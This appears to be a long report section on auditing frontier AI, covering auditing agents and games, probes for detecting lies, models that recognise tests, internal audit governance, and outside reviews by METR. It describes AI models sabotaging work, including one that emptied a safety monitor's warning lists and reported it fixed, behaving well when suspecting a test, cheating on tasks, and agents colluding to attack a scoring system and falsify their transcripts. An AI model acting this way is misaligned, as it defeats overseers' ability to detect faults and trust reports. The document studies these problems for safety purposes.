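The agent often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When a second model generated the text in batches, this technique was the best tool in the study. Results also depended on the agent's prompts. When it could supply the first words of the audited model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway.

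Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Pushing a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. An interpretability tool highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

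The right tool could still make a large difference. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into recognisable themes, it succeeded in 8 of 16. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work for different employers and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

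The list of tools in an access agreement is therefore a poor guide to what an auditor will find. Auditors may gain more from time to learn the tools, and from software that makes them easier to use well, than from another kind of access.

### Three saboteurs among five models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a process closer to a real audit. They asked whether the company's own checks before release would catch a model that was sabotaging its work. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to commit sabotage, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training.

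Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations across roughly 700 scenarios. Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by coin toss one time in 32. In one conversation, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor searched for and reported that the service was fixed.

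On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the overall report, partly because even the two control models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the game tested whether the process catches an easy case. It also left out the pressures of a real release. Bowman wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of a saboteur, but writing this did not delay a product or lose a client. None of these games measures whether an auditor would still report a fault when they had something to lose by doing so, which the Gujarat trial did measure for pollution.

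### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues ask whether more data or computing power can make up for the lack of deeper access when a developer refuses to give it to an auditor.

The researchers start with a property the auditor wants to know, written ψ, such as the size of a model's bias. The auditor receives some information S from the model. A small neural network called a probe, h, turns S into an estimate of ψ, written h(S). The researchers train the probe on examples where they already know ψ, then score its estimates on new ones.

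Three resources limit the probe. Access, ℓ, starts with the model's output alone (ℓ = 0), then adds the numerical scores behind the output (ℓ = 1), then the model's hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Data, n, is the number of queries or transcripts available. Compute, p, is the number of parameters in the probe. For each combination, the researchers keep the best result from all the probe designs they tried:

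P(ℓ, n, p) = best score of any probe with access ℓ, data n and compute p

Combinations of resources that give the same P form a level curve. If a curve connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If adding a resource leaves P unchanged, the auditor gains nothing from it. A better probe might achieve more with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what they allow.

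In the first of three case studies, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The gap is the difference between a model's average scores for two groups. For example, averages of 0.62 and 0.50 give a gap of 0.12. Across 1,650 small models, deeper access reduced the error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them. It makes sense that deeper access helped less, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

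In the second study, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the model's predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the model's scores and all its hidden layers raised the average to roughly 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

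The third study tested whether a probe could tell when a large language model was lying. The researchers used four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which some models had instructions to deceive. The table gives average AUROC.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer with 100 transcripts slightly outperformed 3,000 transcripts without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so an auditor could ask for one layer and give up access to the others. The advantage varied between models. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers continued to help.

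These scores fell sharply when the kind of lie changed. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. Some probes did no better than guessing on models that deliberately chose a different answer under pressure. Training on more transcripts of the original kind of lie often made probes slightly worse on new kinds, perhaps because they learned details peculiar to those transcripts.

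Goyal and colleagues gave their probes labelled examples of the kind of lie they were meant to detect, while the AuditBench agent had to work out what was wrong, as an auditor looking for an unknown fault would. This difference helps to explain why probes of hidden layers did well in the Goyal study when white-box tools disappointed in AuditBench.

In a fairness audit, an auditor with a limited budget should probably spend it on more queries before seeking access to the model's internals. An auditor who suspects the developer of switching responses needs that access, because no number of queries can replace it. For lie detection, an auditor could sensibly request access to one layer first, then a varied set of lies to test on.

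The curves don't include prices, so they can't be used to decide how to divide a budget. The paper's "compute" covers only the size of the probe, at most 200,000 parameters, and not the cost of running a large model through thousands of long tasks. The finding that extra compute rarely helped in two of the studies is therefore no reason to cut an auditor's computing budget. The charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are, just as publishing only the best of three assessments would for a company.

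### Models that recognise a test

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the audit. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs received an order to release another AI model without authorisation. Its written reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the order might be a test, in which case refusing could give it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

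Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by showing a model transcripts and asking whether each comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

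The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues found that changing the questions could move a model's score by up to 0.08, and that scores also depended on which model had written the transcripts. They also had to assume the models answered honestly.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures spontaneous mentions of testing separately. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous mentions, however, fell from 11.0 per cent to 2.3 per cent. An auditor who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. Anthropic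 says that Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026, does not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also change the behaviour an auditor is trying to measure. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes tests for covert actions in which models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But a model may also take more risks if it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

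If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the auditor will see

observed rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × real rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of real situations of a certain kind. An auditor who runs 20 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8^20). If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, the observed rate falls to 2 per cent, and the chance of a clean result rises to about 67 per cent (0.98^20). This hypothetical example shows why a clean result can be weak evidence even after many tests. If the model recognises every test, running more of them won't help.

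More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a model given such a job has good reason to suspect a test.

Another approach is to alter the model's activations so that it treats the test as real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes testing this on a model trained to add certain labels to its Python code only during evaluations. The intervention made the model add the labels less often. An auditor would need white-box access to do this, and wouldn't have a known behavior like the labels to check whether it had worked.

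## Developers' own documents: how internal audits work

Bowman's search for saboteurs was practice for work he also does on Anthropic's real releases. Employees run most of the safety checks at other developers too. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical sequence in which internal teams test whether a model has reached a dangerous capability and, if it has, whether its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

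In everyday use, "internal audit" can mean any check by a developer's own staff. Specialists in corporate governance use the term more narrowly, for a permanent team that reports to the board instead of the executives and examines whether the company's risk management works. A developer can do a lot of internal testing without having such a team.

### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied it to AI developers. The first line is the operating teams, who build the product and manage its risks. At an AI developer these are the researchers and product managers, up to the executives in charge of research or technology. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help and challenge the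 operating teams but still answer to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, usually through a committee of directors who aren't executives.

Suppose a research team reports that its new model can't help anyone break into a computer network. The risk staff would ask whether the team ran all the tests that company policy requires. An internal auditor, who might never run a cyber test, would ask who chose those tests, whether the risk staff had the expertise to question them, and whether anybody changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

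It's less obvious where a developer's safety researchers belong. Schuett advises against simply treating them as risk staff, because technical safety and policy teams rarely see risk management as their job.

The model is common, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but this may be because audits reassure people. Critics also warn that each group may relax because it expects another to catch mistakes, and that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating teams show them.

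Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for the third line at frontier companies. Most directors work part-time, and executives may tell them only what the directors want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. Internal auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody had tested for, sit in when staff interpret worrying results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. They could also receive complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

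Schuett thought, based on public information, that no frontier developer had an internal audit function of this kind as of 2024. Large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft did have internal auditors, but he thought such teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society.

### An audit in five stages

The staged internal audit of AI systems goes back to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their audit takes place before launch and has five stages:

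- Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
- Mapping: they find out who built each part, interview them, and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents on the data and the model, and check that none are missing.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked as most serious.
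- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The documents show that 78 per cent of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test the system on older faces and might recommend retraining it on more varied pictures. Another client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A wrong answer could separate a family or leave a child in danger, so the audit might end with the company cancelling the project. These examples explain the method but don't test whether it finds more faults than ordinary quality control.

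This procedure doesn't fully meet Schuett's definition of internal audit. The auditors may write missing documents themselves, and they help plan the repairs. If they later audited the same product, they would be judging their own work, as Andersen did at Enron. They also measure the system against principles that the company chose, which are easy to satisfy if they are vague. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that insiders share the organisation's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

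Frontier models also change quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would span about three releases. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals. In their judgment, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, cost the most to obtain and are most likely to delay a launch, while controls such as access logs change more slowly and decision-making rules more slowly still.

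They see advantages in having an employee lead internal audit and bring in outside specialists. The employee could read the most sensitive material, and the specialists would supply skills that few internal auditors have. Schuett also expects people who know both auditing and frontier AI to be scarce.

### Who writes, who challenges, who signs

The table compares the decision process at three developers, using only what the companies report about themselves. Their documents are good evidence of what each company has promised, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do just before a launch.

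| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | In-house experts | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| Who challenges it | Other employees, usually with some outside experts | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Internal governance councils |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
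| What reaches the board | The risk report, the decision and the internal criticism, normally after approval | A board committee can review decisions and demand reports; the board can reverse a decision | No specific route in the framework |
| Internal audit of this process | None named | None named | None named, though Alphabet has internal auditors |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive decides and can accept the remaining risk. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must write a safety case before making it generally available. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework's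 February 2025 version listed several internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response.

Anthropic's arrangements are the most detailed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees and interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. The officer could not also be an internal auditor, because they would be examining their own decisions. The policy includes a regular "internal review" of how the company carries it out, but doesn't specify who does the review or who receives the result. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

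Other parts of the policy serve some of the same purposes as an internal audit. Employees can report violations anonymously and choose a recipient outside the officer's reporting line. The board receives quarterly updates, which also cover complaints the company couldn't substantiate. At least 200 employees receive each final risk report unredacted, which makes it harder for a few executives to soften a finding unnoticed.

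None of the bodies named in these documents meets the narrow definition of internal audit. OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's councils are part of management's decision process, and OpenAI's board committee is part of the board that an auditor would report to. Alphabet's auditors could qualify if they examined frontier safety, but the framework gives them no such role. The internal safety teams promised under the White House accord would qualify only if they reported to directors and stayed out of the decisions they examined. The EU's code of practice requires companies to assign someone to assess their risk management and report to the board, but, as Gomez and colleagues explain, companies can choose how, so that role may not qualify either.

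### From a test to a signature

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, and tests didn't give a clear answer. The company's policy at the time set the threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them.

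Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in the policy's change log that this was getting harder to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 anyway. It published a version on 10 February, which METR reviewed.

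This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain result, but the people who made the uncertain judgment also chose the remedy. An internal auditor could have told the board whether the judgment was reasonable before the company relied on it.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, under which it publishes a risk report every three to six months. In-house experts write the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. The report, the decision and the colleagues' criticism go only afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the directors.

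The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This safeguard is useful because that argument is tempting for a company in a race. But the policy doesn't specify who decides when the argument is important enough to trigger the exception.

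Outside review can also come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive more than five weeks after the executives approved the plan. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. The review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. A model meets it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

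### When the company can rewrite the rules

Version 3 also changed what an auditor could check. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keeping risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An auditor can easily check whether a report came out on time, but executives could reasonably dispute an auditor's judgment of whether an argument was "strong".

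Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found several lapses, most of which outsiders would have struggled to discover. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, run tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and changed one test without updating the policy. In one area, its tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

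The company also changed its policy, extending the time between evaluations from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin, which it said its methods couldn't reliably measure. These may have been good decisions, but the same company found the breaches, judged how serious they were and relaxed two of the requirements it had missed. An independent internal auditor could have given the board a separate opinion on whether to improve compliance or change the requirements.

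The policy continues to change quickly. Someone auditing Anthropic's conduct from January to July 2026 would have to apply six successive versions.

### Before training and before release

A review at release comes too late to catch some dangers, because a model can cause harm during training or while employees use it inside the company. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance mostly overlooked internal use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed preparing safety cases before training runs, which would move part of the examination to a point when it is easier to stop.

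An argument made before training starts can't rely on tests of the finished model, so it has to draw on smaller models, forecasts, and evidence that the company can contain and monitor the system during training. The researchers who want to start the run are probably the ones who know enough to write the argument, so the proposal would be much stronger if people outside their chain of command had to challenge what they wrote. An internal auditor could later compare the forecasts with what happened. After several runs, the board would have a record of how often the company's confidence had been justified.

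Internal tests can also stop a release. For example, a developer might cancel a planned launch because its own tests find that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

A company's decision to cancel a release doesn't prove that its internal tests are reliable. A company whose tests catch only one unfit model in ten could still point to a cancelled release, and outsiders rarely learn about the models that should have failed. A cancellation also doesn't show that an independent body was involved, since managers can stop a launch for their own reasons. A fault that appears repeatedly in testing is easier to act on than a faint sign of deception in an otherwise profitable product. The company may also still be running the unreleased model internally.

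### What insiders can see, and what it costs them to say it

Insiders have large practical advantages. They can inspect training data and early versions of a model, and they can question the engineer who chose a test. They know which official procedures people ignore. They can also raise a problem while the design is still easy to change, whereas an outside evaluator may get only a week with a nearly finished model. Anthropic has had a team assigned to show how its alignment methods could fail.

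Internal auditors also face practical pressure. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer. Milder pressure probably matters more often. An auditor who delays a launch may annoy future managers and lower the value of colleagues' shares, and possibly the auditor's own. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead outside auditors from owning shares in the company they examine. Applying the same rule to internal auditors would mean paying them entirely in cash, though shares can be a large part of employees' pay at these companies.

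Reporting directly to the board helps only if the board also controls the internal auditors' budget and decides whether the head of internal audit keeps the job. Otherwise executives can weaken the team without interfering in an audit. Schuett cites research on other industries in which internal auditors sided with the managers they were supposed to monitor, so he considers outside auditors a necessary complement. He also argues that developers shouldn't be left to assess themselves, and that the law may eventually have to require an internal audit function.

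## Case reports of outside reviews

Outside reviewers have published several reports on real frontier systems. The reports show what the reviewers asked, what they saw, and whether the developer changed anything in response. Unlike an auditing game, they can't give a detection rate.

### A government test before release

In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They gave it tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and attacked its safeguards. The US institute, since renamed CAISI, got past the built-in safeguards in most of its attempts, using public jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals). In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI regulation, found the results alarming for both biology and safeguards.

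A test like this shows whether a jailbreak worked, and a second team could repeat the test. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They also examined only the model, so their results don't show whether Anthropic had good reasons for releasing it.

### Ten weeks on one argument

METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report started from the company's own reasoning. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety framework. It considered nine routes to such a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long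 tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team started work on 20 August and published on 28 October. Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team and samples of test data. It also let METR ask Apollo Research about an early version of the model. METR then listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, which could teach a model to have them without writing them down.

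Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. Anthropic already had the relevant records but examined them properly only after METR's questions, which is good evidence that an outside reviewer who asks specific questions is valuable.

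To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack, and METR could also approach other staff privately. METR had completed one interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistency. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

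A dishonest developer could probably have got through this review. It could have lied on the checklist about something only a few people knew, or chosen flattering samples of data, and one interview would have been unlikely to expose either. The review is much better at finding honest mistakes, as it did with the question about training pressure.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model hiding its motives would have to plan this in its written reasoning, where monitors could see it. METR replied that concealment could be "instinctual", a habit learned in training that needs no plan. A model might recognise tests in the same way. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given its limited abilities and what was known about earlier models.

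The reviewers also gave less weight to auditing games than Anthropic did. Anthropic had cited games with planted faults, including the one by Marks and colleagues, as evidence that its checks work. METR was not surprised that auditors caught such broad, easily triggered faults, especially with access to the training data. The games provided little evidence about subtler or rarer faults.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original issues no longer appeared.

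### Two weeks on Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed the next sabotage report faster, receiving it on 11 February 2026 and sending Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and the two sides discussed the report in Slack and in comments on the document. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though this time it had two major disagreements with the report's argument.

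One of METR's criticisms concerned evaluation awareness. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them or how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so the assessment may have missed more. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. METR did not test the two models under identical conditions, so the comparison is rough.

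The other disagreement was about how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous capabilities. Its decision that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do this within three months, even with better tools. But five had at first answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, and all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question. METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them, and it couldn't tell how much. Having an outsider ask the follow-up questions would have been an easy way to reduce this doubt.

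Anthropic told METR privately that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a forbidden side task had methodological problems, so the model was probably worse at this than reported. This mildly reassured METR about the model, but it also made METR think other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have problems nobody had caught.

METR was confident in its conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have that evidence, so METR's agreement in March is weak support for thinking that two weeks of review would be enough to decide whether to launch a model.

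Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones in its second review. The removed issues were largely about how Anthropic had made its argument, such as not stating clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The objections about evaluation awareness remained. METR had already raised this as a significant issue in October, so Anthropic seems to have been quicker to improve the text than to run the experiments that would settle the question.

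METR published both reviews, although its contract let Anthropic veto publication. METR (2026) recommends reading the first one, because it covers the report as METR received it. This is useful because someone who saw only the revised report and the second review would think better of Anthropic's original reasoning than it deserved.

In May, METR was more critical of a different Anthropic document. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers can evidently publish an unfavorable verdict even when they depend on the company for access.

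### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The companies also provided confidential information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of an exercise in which it had attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. It organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

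METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious attempt to shut it down. The conclusion applies only to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

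METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then chose which confidential details METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, even if it did so because it disliked its private report.

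A silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose one company in five has poor controls. After reading their private reports, 60 per cent of the companies with poor controls leave, along with 10 per cent of the others. Among the companies that stay, the share with poor controls is

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10

In this invented example, readers would see poor controls at one company in ten, half the true rate. Readers of a real report couldn't correct for the effect either unless they knew how many companies had left.

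METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected only to significant redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

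Leaving out a claim that is both weak and irrelevant is ordinary editing, but METR had a reason to judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones, and outsiders can't check whether it did. Avoiding comparisons is also a drawback for customers and regulators, who would very much like to know which of the four companies monitored its agents best. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and it recommended clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

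### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). As usual, METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

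The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's plans for preventing another one. The agreed dates also excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. So the investigation could explain in detail what the agents did without addressing whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

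The team found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received test tasks that turned out to be impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. The attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of them small trials of the technique. The investigators found no sign of more ambitious attempts but couldn't rule them out. Any auditor of AI agents faces this problem, since transcripts are usually the main evidence and a capable agent may be able to tamper with them.

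OpenAI planned for the team to stay two days. As Reuters reported in October, the visit grew to six days over three trips after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two trips they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search would tend to miss agents that had used the message board but not attacked anyone. On the third trip they had 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the board.

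The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a shared project, but on the last trip they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that was directing much of the work. They also used the time to check the new data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

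A team of three couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

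GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception in the analysis, although it saw no examples of it. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict but would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

METR had described the access that a thorough investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The table compares that access with what OpenAI provided.

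| What METR says a thorough investigation needs | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, many missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
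| Automated searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

### What OpenAI changed in the text

OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. The team's private report had quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. The company also removed some figures, along with details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

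OpenAI also commented on the writing, and in response the investigators made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their conclusions, but wrote that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this had affected their judgment calls.

It's hard to know how much these edits mattered. Companies often correct real errors in a draft, and making a report clearer helps everyone, but changing its emphasis can alter a reader's impression without changing any facts. After the Opus 4.6 review, METR published two versions and listed the differences. Doing the same here, with the confidential material removed from both, would have let readers judge the edits.

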